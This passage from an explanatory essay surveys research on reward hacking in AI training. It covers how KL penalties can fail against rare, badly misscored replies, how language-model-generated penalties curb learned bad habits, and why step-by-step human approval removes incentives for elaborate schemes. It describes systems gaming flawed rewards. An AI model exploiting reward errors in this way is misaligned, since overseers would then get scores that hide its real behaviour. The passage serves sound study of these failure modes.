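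Whether the KL penalty works may depend on how large the errors in the reward can get. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove that the penalty can fail completely if the probability of an error falls too slowly as errors get larger. Suppose the reference model gives a nonsense reply a probability of one in a trillion, and the reward wrongly scores it at a million. Producing that reply once in 1,000 replies adds 1,000 to the average reward, but only about 0.02 nats of drift from the reference model. The reward models they measured did not seem to have errors like this, but the researchers warn that future ones might.

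Some researchers correct the reward instead. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, had a language model periodically read the system's writing and add penalties for bad habits that the reward seemed to encourage. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the original reward alone kept raising the score but eventually worsened results on outside tests. With the added penalties, training could run longer and gave better final results. This method catches only habits that the language model notices, whereas a limit on drift also applies to habits nobody has thought of.

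Developers also have to consider how a safety limit affects performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, rejects making systems optimise less strongly across the board, because this would restrict all their planning and reduce performance too much. It is more favourable to training that ignores long-term outcomes and relies on human approval of each step, which removes the incentive for elaborate schemes, though the person approving the steps still has to recognise a bad one.

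Researchers could test the choice of baseline much more directly by training one reference model on the records of carefully chosen people and another on all recorded behaviour. They could then give both the same flawed reward and the same limit on drift from their original behaviour. Counting the harmful acts each system learned would show how much protection comes from staying close to humans and how much from choosing the right ones.
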